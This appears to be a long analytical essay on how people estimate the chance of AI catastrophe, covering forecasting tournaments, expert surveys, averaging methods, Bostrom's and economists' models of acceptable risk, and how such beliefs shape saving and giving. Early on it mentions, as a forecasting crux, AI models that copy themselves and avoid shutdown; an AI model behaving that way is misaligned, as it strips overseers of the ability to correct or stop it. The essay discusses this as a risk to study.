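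Participants spent much of the time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. A question can be important and still not be a crux. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, Eve estimates a 3% chance of doom and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Her 3% estimate would stay the same whether or not the attack happened, so the question is not a crux for her.

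Suppose a worried participant estimates a 20% chance of doom and thinks there is a 50% chance that testers will find an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they find one, her estimate will rise to 26%, and if they don't, it will fall to 14%. A skeptic starts at 0.12% and gives the finding a 10% chance. His estimate would rise to 0.75% with the finding or fall to 0.05% without it. Each person's two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely that person thinks they are, have to average out to the present one, because someone who expects their estimate to change on average should already have changed it.

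A finding would widen the gap between these two from about 20 points to 25, and the absence of one would narrow it to 14. They can expect to end up closer only because they disagree about how likely a finding is. If the true chance is 30%, halfway between their guesses, the gap would shrink by an average of 2.5 points, or about 13%.

The real cruxes closed less of the gap. One of the best would be expected to close 1.2 points of a typical pair's 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. That crux, which was similar to the example, was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics said a demonstration would shift their views, though theory had not. Years of progress without one would somewhat reassure the worried group. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to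 a demonstration than anything the skeptics had seen in 2023, though breaking into a company is different from evading shutdown.

The two groups mostly found different questions informative. The most informative questions for the worried participants were about alignment research, while those for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, mattered little to either group. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people base their estimates partly on what their peers think.

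### What they disagreed about underneath

The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the worried group's was 2045.

The institute traced the gap to four expectations:

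- how soon AI will be far more capable than people at everything relevant
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The worried group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%. These figures are little help to someone estimating their own risk, because most of that period falls after their death. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. That is about 19 times their figure for existential catastrophe, but it includes futures in which people survive and live unhappily.

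The groups based these expectations on different comparisons. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The worried group thought of the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The choice of comparison largely determines the estimate, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that for AI, analysts can make that choice only by intuition.

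Worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the study suggested that they have to, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the past. Another reader agreed but thought this didn't make the arguments more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He added that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe in the danger, because it makes their work some of the most important in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

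The point about motives is fair, but it applies to both sides. A superforecaster's reputation depends on a method that relies heavily on past frequencies, and accepting the argument would mean admitting that the method fails on the largest question it has been used to answer. The worried group began its summary of its own view with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics left this claim out when they summarized the same view. The survival method starts from it, and someone who doesn't accept it will find the rest of the argument much weaker.

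### Does knowing the arguments raise the number?

People who work on AI safety often suspect that skeptics haven't read enough. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. He asked how well they knew certain terms and whether they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

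About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which covers ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

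Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation between familiarity and skepticism is weak, at −0.23, and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It could also come largely from safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. If safety researchers rated their knowledge of the term two points above everyone else's, which is a guess, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many of them probably chose that work because they were already worried.

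Field's survey also included an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. He randomly assigned people to read either one of three short warnings about technology or an ordinary magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If learning the arguments raised concern, those who read a warning should have become more worried than those who read the article. Responses shifted slightly toward concern, but there was no statistically clear effect. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and reading for less than five minutes may not be enough to change a professional's mind.

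People had more time to hear the arguments at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments from a moderator for 35 minutes, and then from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

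Soares's audience shows how strongly selection can affect survey results. Before he spoke, its average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5%, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement in 2024, as had 70% of American voters in 2023. Opinion may have changed since then, but the 53-point gap between the audience and the undergraduates, two groups at or near the same university, probably has more to do with who chose to attend.

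Afterwards the average was 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
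|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Soares co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and people gave their second answer right after hearing him. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. Still, it is plausible that an hour of argument changes newcomers' answers, at least briefly.

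Before the talk, the better-informed members of the audience were no more worried than the others. This seems to count against the idea that knowledge raises concern, but it could also be explained by who chose to attend. People who have read a lot about the subject may attend out of curiosity, while people who know nothing about it probably attend only if the title already alarms them.

Both explanations are probably right about some people. Newcomers become more worried when they hear the case, and worried people go looking for it. Neither explains the estimates of the superforecasters, who spent months with the arguments, or of the 11 skeptics, whose median rose by 0.02 percentage points after about 80 hours. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Familiarity with arguments about AI, such as instrumental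 convergence, would not explain that pattern, which suggests a more general difference in outlook.

### Billions of times apart

The medians hide most of the disagreement. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, shows that the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a ten-billion-fold difference. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate for 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding several who answered exactly zero. Across all participants, estimates for 2100 still ranged from about 1 in a million to 37% after excluding the zeros and the top and bottom 5% of answers.

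One reason is that people have trouble recognizing a bad guess about the probability of a rare event. Someone who does not know the population of Tanzania can still see that 20 billion is too high and 10,000 too low. But one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion all feel "very unlikely", and few people have any experience that would help them distinguish these probabilities.

Data on smaller disasters don't help much. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of attacks falls steadily as the death toll rises, and extends the trend to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the data only cover death tolls up to the thousands, and extinction would mean about ten million times more deaths. If the trend line bends down even slightly, the estimate could be a thousand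 times lower. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so there isn't yet a trend to extend, and any trend would describe only today's systems.

Wanting to seem modest can also distort people's estimates. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, estimating the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Ed worries that being 99% sure it won't happen would sound arrogant, so he gives it a 5% chance. Geologists' best figure is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. A person who gives 5% for AI because anything lower would seem overconfident may be making the same mistake. However, Ed could have looked up a geological record. There is no such record for AI, and a very low figure requires great confidence in some argument that the danger is small.

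Estimates built from several steps also spread out, because errors multiply. Suppose each of six probabilities is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, independently of the others. Their product will typically be off by a factor of 2 to the power of √6, or about 5.5. Two people who err by that much in opposite directions will give estimates about 30 times apart. That might explain the difference between 1% and 30%, but not a difference of a factor of billions.

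Imitation narrows the spread of estimates and makes a group look more certain than it should. If a respected person says 5%, others may start from that number, and 5% becomes the moderate position whether or not the first person was right. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four were exactly 5%. One participant who put extinction at 22% suspected that others had treated the best-known high estimates as a ceiling because they didn't want to seem crazier than the people already known for worrying.

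Most of the disagreement makes no practical difference, even though the estimates differ by a factor of billions. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in a million and someone who thinks it is 1 in 100 billion would make the same plans. The disagreement that matters to a person's life is between about 0.1% and 50%, and a good share of the experts' estimates for 2100 fall in that range.

### Three averages of the same five people

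When answers are this spread out, the choice of averaging method can affect the summary figure more than any one person's opinion does. Suppose five people put the chance of dying from AI by 2100 at 1 in a million, 0.1%, 3%, 20% and 70%. The median is 3% and the mean is 18.6%.

The logarithmic average that some forecasters use is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

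(0.000001 × 0.001001 × 0.0309 × 0.25 × 2.333)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0071

Odds of 0.0071 to 1 are a probability of 0.7%. The three summaries of the same five opinions are therefore 0.7%, 3% and 18.6%. They also react very differently when one person changes their mind:

| Change | Geometric mean of odds | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 3% | 18.6% |
| The lowest estimate falls from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion | 0.07% | 3% | 18.6% |
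| The lowest estimate falls to exactly zero | 0% | 3% | 18.6% |
| The highest estimate rises from 70% to 95% | 1.1% | 3% | 23.6% |

The strangest result is in the second row, where one skeptic swaps one negligible number for another and the group's estimate falls tenfold. The real tournament data show a similar effect. After conversion to a yearly risk of extinction from AI, and without the seven answers of exactly zero, the geometric mean of odds is 0.0055%, the median is 0.013%, and the mean is 0.12%, or 22 times the geometric mean.

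On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. That is a good reason to use medians for ordinary forecasts, where individual errors tend to cancel out. It supports using them for extinction less strongly, because participants fell into camps on that question and the median depends on how many people the organizers invited from each.

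The mean suits a reader who thinks each of the five people is equally likely to have the right number, because that reader's own probability is then the plain average. The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks all five are estimating the same thing with errors that multiply, and that the skeptic literally means 1 in a million. That last belief is hard to justify after the experiment in which college graduates' estimates fell 750,000-fold when the format changed. But the mean depends heavily on the person who said 70%, whose estimate contributes 14 of its 18.6 points, so a reader who uses it should examine that person's reasons most closely.

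## Weighing death from AI against a longer life through AI

Someone who thinks they have a 10% chance of being killed by AI might still want people to build it, because they will eventually die without it. If very capable AI cured the main diseases and stopped aging, people who survived its arrival could live for centuries. The 2023 simulation of an American born in 2001 gave a 35% chance of dying from AGI and a 43% chance of living to see aging solved.

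### The break-even risk

Suppose a person has 40 years left without advanced AI, and 1,000 years if it arrives now and goes well. If it goes badly, they die at once. When the risk of dying is r, they can expect (1 − r) × 1,000 years on average, so the gamble gives them more years if

(1 − r) × 1,000 > 40, or r < 96%

At a 10% risk they can expect 900 years instead of 40.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from nearly the same calculation. It assumes that after a success people would live another 1,400 years on average, as they would if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. The highest acceptable risk of death is then 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the 40 expected without it, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette,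 because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease.

He told critics that he does not call a 97% risk acceptable, and that the figure only marks the point where life expectancy stops rising. The figure also depends on valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the first, and on being sure that AI will cure aging if it doesn't kill everyone. The table shows how the 96% changes with those assumptions.

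| Change to the gamble | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Value rises with the square root of years, so 1,000 years are worth five times as much as 40 | 80% |
| Years after the next 100 are worth nothing | 60% |
| Each year is worth 3% less than the one before it | About 30% |
| Medicine has a 20% chance of giving the person 1,000 years without AI | 77% |
| AI that goes well has only a 10% chance of giving the person 1,000 years, and otherwise leaves them with 40 | 71% |
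| The same, with a 1% chance | 19% |
| The 3% discount and the 10% chance together | 4% |

Discounting has a large effect because it makes the distant centuries nearly worthless. At 3% a year, the next 40 years are worth about 23 of today's years and the next 1,000 about 33. A 10% chance of gaining the ten-year difference is worth one year, which is too little to justify much risk to the other 23. But if AI also made every year of life twice as good, the limit in the last row would rise from 4% to 52%. A person's answer can therefore depend more on what they expect from a good outcome than on their estimate of the danger.

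Some people feel that 70 or 80 good years are enough, but Bostrom suspects they are thinking of the illness and loneliness of old age, which AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people want to go on living, but it doesn't measure how much anyone would value living past 800.

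### Now or later

These calculations compare AI now with no AI ever. Often the real choice is between AI now and safer AI later. A year's delay costs a person something only if they die of another cause during that year and AI would have gone well. If h is their yearly chance of dying from other causes, waiting pays when

fall in AI risk during the year > h × (1 − r)

When r is small, the right-hand side is close to h. (The year of waiting is also a year of life, which lowers the bar by about 0.1 percentage points if the prize is 1,000 years.)

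Suppose the risk of death from AI is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of delay then cuts the risk by two percentage points. A 40-year-old American has a 0.22% chance of dying that year and a 65-year-old a 1.27% chance, so both should want to wait. But each further year removes less risk, while their chance of dying rises with age. The 65-year-old should want to stop waiting after about four years, and the 40-year-old after about 15. An 85-year-old should want no delay, provided the cure for aging comes soon after AI does. If the cure took another ten years, more than two thirds of 85-year-olds would die before getting it even if AI arrived today.

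Bostrom works out the best delay for an average person. These are some of his results, without discounting:

| AI risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly falls are shares of the remaining risk. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the job is soon done. (The full table has a misprint, which a reader found: for a 95% risk falling 1% a year, the delay should be about 31.4 years instead of 14.3.)

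The short delays result largely from one simplification. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than ten times the rate for a 40-year-old American. He also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At a constant 0.8%, the best delay for a 20% risk falling 10% a year would be about 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay for people now alive is somewhat shorter because their death rate will rise as they age, but the model still overstates their risk of dying in the early years of a delay.

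Discounting also favors waiting. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years.

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly to AGI and then pause before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would pause at that point because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario where AGI is five years away, the best pause once it exists is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, or 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. He warns that a badly run pause could push development toward less careful groups, and says that his models do not support any particular policy by themselves.

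### Children, parents and future generations

Few people consider only their own lifespan. A grandparent who would benefit from getting AI sooner may prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake, and a young adult may want it sooner to help aging parents. If a 65-year-old gives equal weight to the life of a 25-year-old daughter, the relevant yearly chance of dying is the average of theirs, about 0.7%. That is roughly half the parent's own figure, so a year's delay needs to reduce the risk of death from AI by only about half as much to be worthwhile. Bostrom thinks such concerns roughly cancel out across the population.

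The risk of death from AI and the chance of a longer life offset each other only among people already alive. Extinction would also prevent later generations from being born, and Bostrom deliberately leaves them out. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial extinction risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. This lowered life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk of extinction when AI arrives from 18.6% to 6.3%. Many parents would probably accept that trade, so the case for haste is weak for anyone who cares even moderately about future generations.

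Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more risk than would be rational for humanity as a whole. In the model, risks of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity.

Several critics object to the whole approach. One argued that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have staked humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Another said that the simplest version of the model treats a 97% chance of extinction as equivalent to killing 97% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to advance, even when the expected years of life are the same. He thinks the self-interested view could be part of a sensible guide, but does not endorse it as a complete one. In *full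 speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

The models also leave out futures worse than death. A small group that controlled a very powerful AI might keep everyone else alive in servitude, and a cure for aging would then prolong their misery. Someone who takes that possibility seriously should accept less risk than the break-even figures.

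### Risking extinction for economic growth

Economists have asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) assumes that AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time, immediate risk of killing everyone. Without AI, people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. In a second version of the model, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

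The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2 or more, consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling, and Jones assumes that people in the United States are already fairly close to it.

| Risk aversion | Highest risk worth taking for faster growth | Highest risk if AI also halves the death rate |
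|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk when risk aversion is 2, because the benefit people get from consumption has an upper limit. Longer life has no such limit, since an extra year is as valuable as a year lost to extinction. If Jones is right, people who already live comfortably have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth, and the case for taking a large risk has to rest mostly on medicine. He notes that poorer people have more to gain from growth and may reasonably accept more risk.

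A small change in the assumed risk can also reverse the conclusion. In a simpler version, Jones sets risk aversion at 1 and assumes that AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. Under these assumptions, society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a total risk of about one in three to become 55 times richer. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not use AI at all.

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches much lower limits. In their main example, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and individuals live no longer than before. If risk aversion is 1, society should accept up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction. At 1.5, the value they prefer, the limit is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. (The text of the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, apparently because someone added a percent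 sign to 0.0028.)

At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's limit of 4.9% is more than 4,000 times Growiec and Prettner's, mainly because the two models make different assumptions about how well off people already are. Both models include a level of consumption at which life is worth no more than death. Jones's figures imply that Americans consume about seven times that level, while Growiec and Prettner's published limits are consistent with present consumption of about 47,000 times that level. People that rich would already be close to the model's ceiling on wellbeing, so growth could add hardly anything. If present consumption were instead 50 times that level, roughly Jones's gap between the United States and the poorest countries, Growiec and Prettner's preferred limit would rise from 0.28% to about 9%. Because the 0.28% depends so heavily on this assumption, it is weak evidence that society should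 refuse almost any risk.

These limits are for society, so they do not apply directly to one person's choice. Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people consider extinction worse, which implies a lower limit.

### Micromorts and everyday caution

No individual can decide when superintelligence arrives, but anyone who expects a very long life has more to lose in an ordinary accident. Such risks can be measured in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. A 25-year-old American has a 0.09% chance of dying each year, which is 900 micromorts, or about two and a half a day. Hubinger's estimate of 10% over a decade, spread evenly, adds about 10,500 a year, or 29 a day.

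One micromort shortens life by an average of 21 minutes for someone with 40 years left, and by nearly nine hours for someone who expects 1,000 years. If a parachute jump carries 10 micromorts, the first person loses an average of three and a half hours, which may be worth it for an exciting afternoon, and the second loses more than three and a half days. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of living 1,000 years, and otherwise expects 40, loses about 12 hours.

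People who discount the future should change their habits less than people who don't. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,000 years of life are worth about 43% more than 40, so a given risk of death is only about 43% worse for them than it would be without AI. Someone who is almost certain that AI will kill everyone within ten years should worry less about accidents than other people do, since a micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death) shortens their life expectancy by about five minutes at most.

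Caution would still matter after a cure for aging. Bostrom notes that most deaths between the ages of 20 and 25 in rich countries have external causes, such as accidents. His figure of 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if they kept facing those dangers at the present rate. Halving the rate would double the figure to 2,800 years.

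## Saving, spending and giving

Someone who expects AI to kill them soon has a reason to save less, and a few people who work on AI safety have already stopped paying into their pensions. Whether that is sensible depends partly on how likely they think it is that AI will kill them, but also on what they think will happen if they live. Someone who expects to live for centuries, for example, has a reason to save more than other people do.

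### Death as a discount rate

A saver gives up some spending now to spend more later, and loses out if they die first. Economists therefore add the yearly chance of death to the discount rate, the rate at which future money loses value relative to money today. If savings earn 4% a year after inflation and AI has a 1% chance of killing the saver each year, the expected amount they will live to spend grows by about 3% a year. If the chance is 5%, that amount shrinks by about 1% a year.

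A person facing a 1% annual hazard of death has a 74% chance of surviving 30 years (0.99^30). At a 5% hazard, the chance is 21% (0.95^30). A dollar saved at 4% interest grows to $3.24 in that time. Multiplying that by the chance of living to spend it gives an expected value of $2.40 at the 1% hazard and 70 cents at the 5% hazard.

Saving for retirement can make sense even if it returns only 70 cents on the dollar on average, for much the same reason that people buy home insurance. Insurance also pays out less than it costs on average, but the money comes when they need it most. A saver who dies before retiring gives up some spending they would have enjoyed, but someone who reaches old age with no savings has no income, and each dollar would be worth far more to them than it was when they had a salary.

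Suppose a 35-year-old works for another 30 years, expects to live 15 years after retiring unless AI kills her, and saves the same share of her pay every year. Her savings earn 4% a year until she retires, and each doubling of her spending adds the same amount of well-being. The table shows the saving rate that gives her the most well-being on average, with and without a state pension worth 30% of her salary.

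| Yearly chance of dying from AI | Chance of reaching retirement | Best saving rate without a pension | Best saving rate with a pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 33% | 28% |
| 1% | 74% | 28% | 23% |
| 5% | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| 10% | 4% | 3% | 0% |

At an annual hazard of 1%, close to Hubinger's 10% over a decade, she should save only slightly less than someone who sees no danger. At 5% she should save much less, but still something. If she minded poverty in old age more than the table assumes (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1) and had no pension, the 5% hazard would lower her best saving rate only from 27% to 17%. The pension makes a large difference at high hazards because it already protects her if she survives.

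She would do slightly better by saving less at first and more later. At a 5% hazard, her chance of reaching retirement rises from 21% to 46% if she survives the first 15 years, so a dollar saved then is more likely to be useful.

Extinction also removes one of the usual reasons to save, which is to leave money to one's children. Children can inherit from a parent who dies of a heart attack, but nobody inherits if AI kills everyone. A 1% risk of extinction should therefore reduce a parent's saving more than a 1% risk of a fatal heart attack.

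A high hazard makes early access to savings more valuable. Many Americans save through a 401(k), an employer-run retirement account, and usually pay a 10% penalty on withdrawals before age 59½. At a hazard of 5% a year, a 35-year-old has a 28% chance of reaching 60. In many of the cases where she dies sooner, she might have some warning and could use accessible savings to move somewhere safer or enjoy the time left.

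Even so, she shouldn't turn down an employer's contribution. If her employer adds $50 to every $100 she pays in, she could withdraw the $150 early, lose $15 to the penalty, and still have $135 before income tax instead of $100. This works only if her plan allows early withdrawals, which many plans restrict for current employees.

### People who stopped paying in

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was in his late twenties and was not putting money into his 401(k). He told Marketplace, in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, that he thought the long-term probability of catastrophe was substantial and wanted his money to be "more liquid" so he would be ready for events such as an armed conflict involving AI. Accessible money would be useful to him only if he had some chance of surviving such an event, so he had a reason to avoid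 locked accounts but not to stop saving.

Nate Soares, whose talk at Harvard raised many listeners' estimates, has a more direct reason not to save for retirement, since he doubts humanity will last another ten years. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in *The Atlantic* that August, reported that he was not saving. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, quotes him as saying on a podcast hosted by the magazine's chief executive in October 2026 that he still has the account he opened at Google but hasn't paid into it for ten years. Asked whether he thought humanity had less than an even chance of lasting another ten years, he replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point".

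A 50% risk over ten years is equivalent to a risk of 6.7% a year. If that risk continued for 30 years, the 35-year-old in the table would have a one-in-eight chance of reaching retirement and, allowing for the state pension, should save about 1% of her pay. Soares's decision is therefore roughly consistent with his estimate, especially since he already has some savings. But if he is wrong, he will have missed making the contributions that would have had the most time to grow.

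Other evidence is weaker. *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) takes its title from a conversation at a London party in 2022, which Tobes recounts from memory. An AI alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension because they all doubted they would need it. The title exaggerates, since the minimum pension still involves putting some money in.

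The following year Tobes organized an event on AI policy. About 70 people attended, and many marked their views on a wall chart. The largest group expected AGI in about 20 years and gave it a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. Several others expected it in about seven years and gave it a 75% chance of killing everyone. Someone 30 years from retirement would have a 75% chance of living to retire under the first view and a 25% chance under the second, close to the 1% and 5% rows of the table. People in the largest group had little reason to change their pensions.

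### Plenty and unemployment

Some people who say that AI makes saving pointless expect it to kill them, while others expect it to make everyone rich, so they won't need a pension. A third common belief, that AI will take people's jobs, is usually a reason to save more, because a person who may lose their salary has a greater need for savings and may need them well before retirement.

*Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk told a podcast in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." He said this because he expected AI and robots to remove nearly all limits on goods and services, including medical care, and to give everyone an income that would buy whatever they wanted. He also warned that such a world could bring social unrest, because people whose jobs no longer mattered might lose their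 sense of purpose. His advice about retirement saving doesn't depend on his separate estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity.

Rogelberg (2026) reported in June that Musk was still predicting the end of money in the weeks before SpaceX's stock market listing made him the world's first trillionaire. Musk will be comfortable in old age whether or not he is right, but someone with no savings who follows his advice will be poor if the abundance arrives late or goes mostly to other people.

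The Straits Times column *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement* argues that saving makes sense even if AI does very well. If AI cures cancer, people will have more years of retirement to pay for. They will probably still want human carers, whose wages could rise as other work becomes cheaper. If AI disappoints, share prices could fall and stay low for years, and governments would have less tax revenue for pensions. The columnist accepts that nobody would need savings if AI killed everyone, but says this possibility should not dictate anyone's retirement strategy. That is right if "dictate" means deciding the whole plan, but even an unlikely possibility can be a reason to save somewhat less.

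Gulf News' *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* adds that people have to decide how much to save while they are still earning, before they know what housing or care will cost when they are old. In its example, AI lowers a worker's monthly bills by 100 dirhams but also reduces their shifts, so they earn 400 dirhams less and end up 300 dirhams a month worse off, even though the economy is richer. A universal income might make up the difference, but a migrant worker in the United Arab Emirates can't yet know which country would pay it.

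These beliefs are easy to mix up. Sharon Korinek, who used to do financial work for companies, told Marketplace that she and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, were taking an extra, very expensive vacation and not saving for their two children's college education. They expected AI to become smarter than most people, which made a degree seem pointless. That is a reason to avoid an account meant for college fees, but not obviously a reason to spend the money, because children who can't find work in twenty years may need their parents' help for longer.

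### Giving savings away

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who now works on an early warning system for engineered pandemics, has used his savings to try to reduce the danger. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, May 25, 2026) says that he and his wife Julia had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew $72,000 from their savings so that they could give 81% of their income, about $142,000. They still paid about $52,000 into retirement accounts, but writing the post persuaded him that they should stop contributing.

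In his predictions for 2028, Kaufman gave about a 10% chance to futures that go so badly that he would not be there to write another post. He asked readers not to put much weight on the number. One reader calculated that, at 10%, AI would account for about 95% of his risk of dying in the next two years. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives an American man of 40 a 0.64% chance of dying within two years, which makes AI's share 94% if AI is responsible for the whole 10%. Kaufman said only that AI was the main reason he expected large changes. The same reader thought 10% was far too high and put the risk below 1%. At 1%, AI's share would still be about 61%, because so few people die at 40.

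Kaufman expects most of his risk of being killed by AI to come soon. His 10% risk over two years is about 5% a year, which would add up to 79% if it continued for 30 years, but in an offhand reply he put his total risk at about 20% by mid-2030 and 25% by 2040. On those figures, the risk of death reduces the expected value of money he might use in the 2040s by only about a quarter, which is too little to explain why he would stop paying into a pension.

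The rest of his reasoning covers roughly three possibilities for the futures in which he lives. If AI went very badly, long-term savings would be mostly useless. If it went very well, his family wouldn't need the money. The third possibility was that AI wouldn't matter much. He thought savings would improve his family's life only in this last case, which he considered increasingly unlikely.

This gives little weight to futures in which people survive AI but struggle. Kaufman's predictions for 2028 include a 35% chance of "weird" futures that are neither fatal nor clearly good, and a 45% chance that the world hasn't changed substantially. If savings were useful only in the unchanged world, a saved dollar would be worth 45% of its usual value. But if AI had taken many people's jobs in the weird futures, and each dollar mattered twice as much there, a saved dollar would be worth 0.45 + 0.35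 × 2, or 115% of its usual value. He would then have more reason to save than someone who expected nothing to change.

Kaufman considered this and doubted that somewhat larger savings would help much in a bad future that people survived. He may be right about his own family, which would have about $1 million left after paying off their house. He estimates that this and the rent from their tenants would bring in about $100,000 a year. Few people are in that position. In the replies to *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, one reader with much smaller retirement savings said the post made them slightly anxious. Another had already given away so much that they had very little accessible money, which is risky for anyone who expects sudden change.

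Giving early is easier to justify than spending early, because a donation can only help prevent a catastrophe if it is made beforehand. Kaufman also expected people who had made money from AI to start donating soon, and thought that gifts made before then could build organizations able to use those larger sums well.

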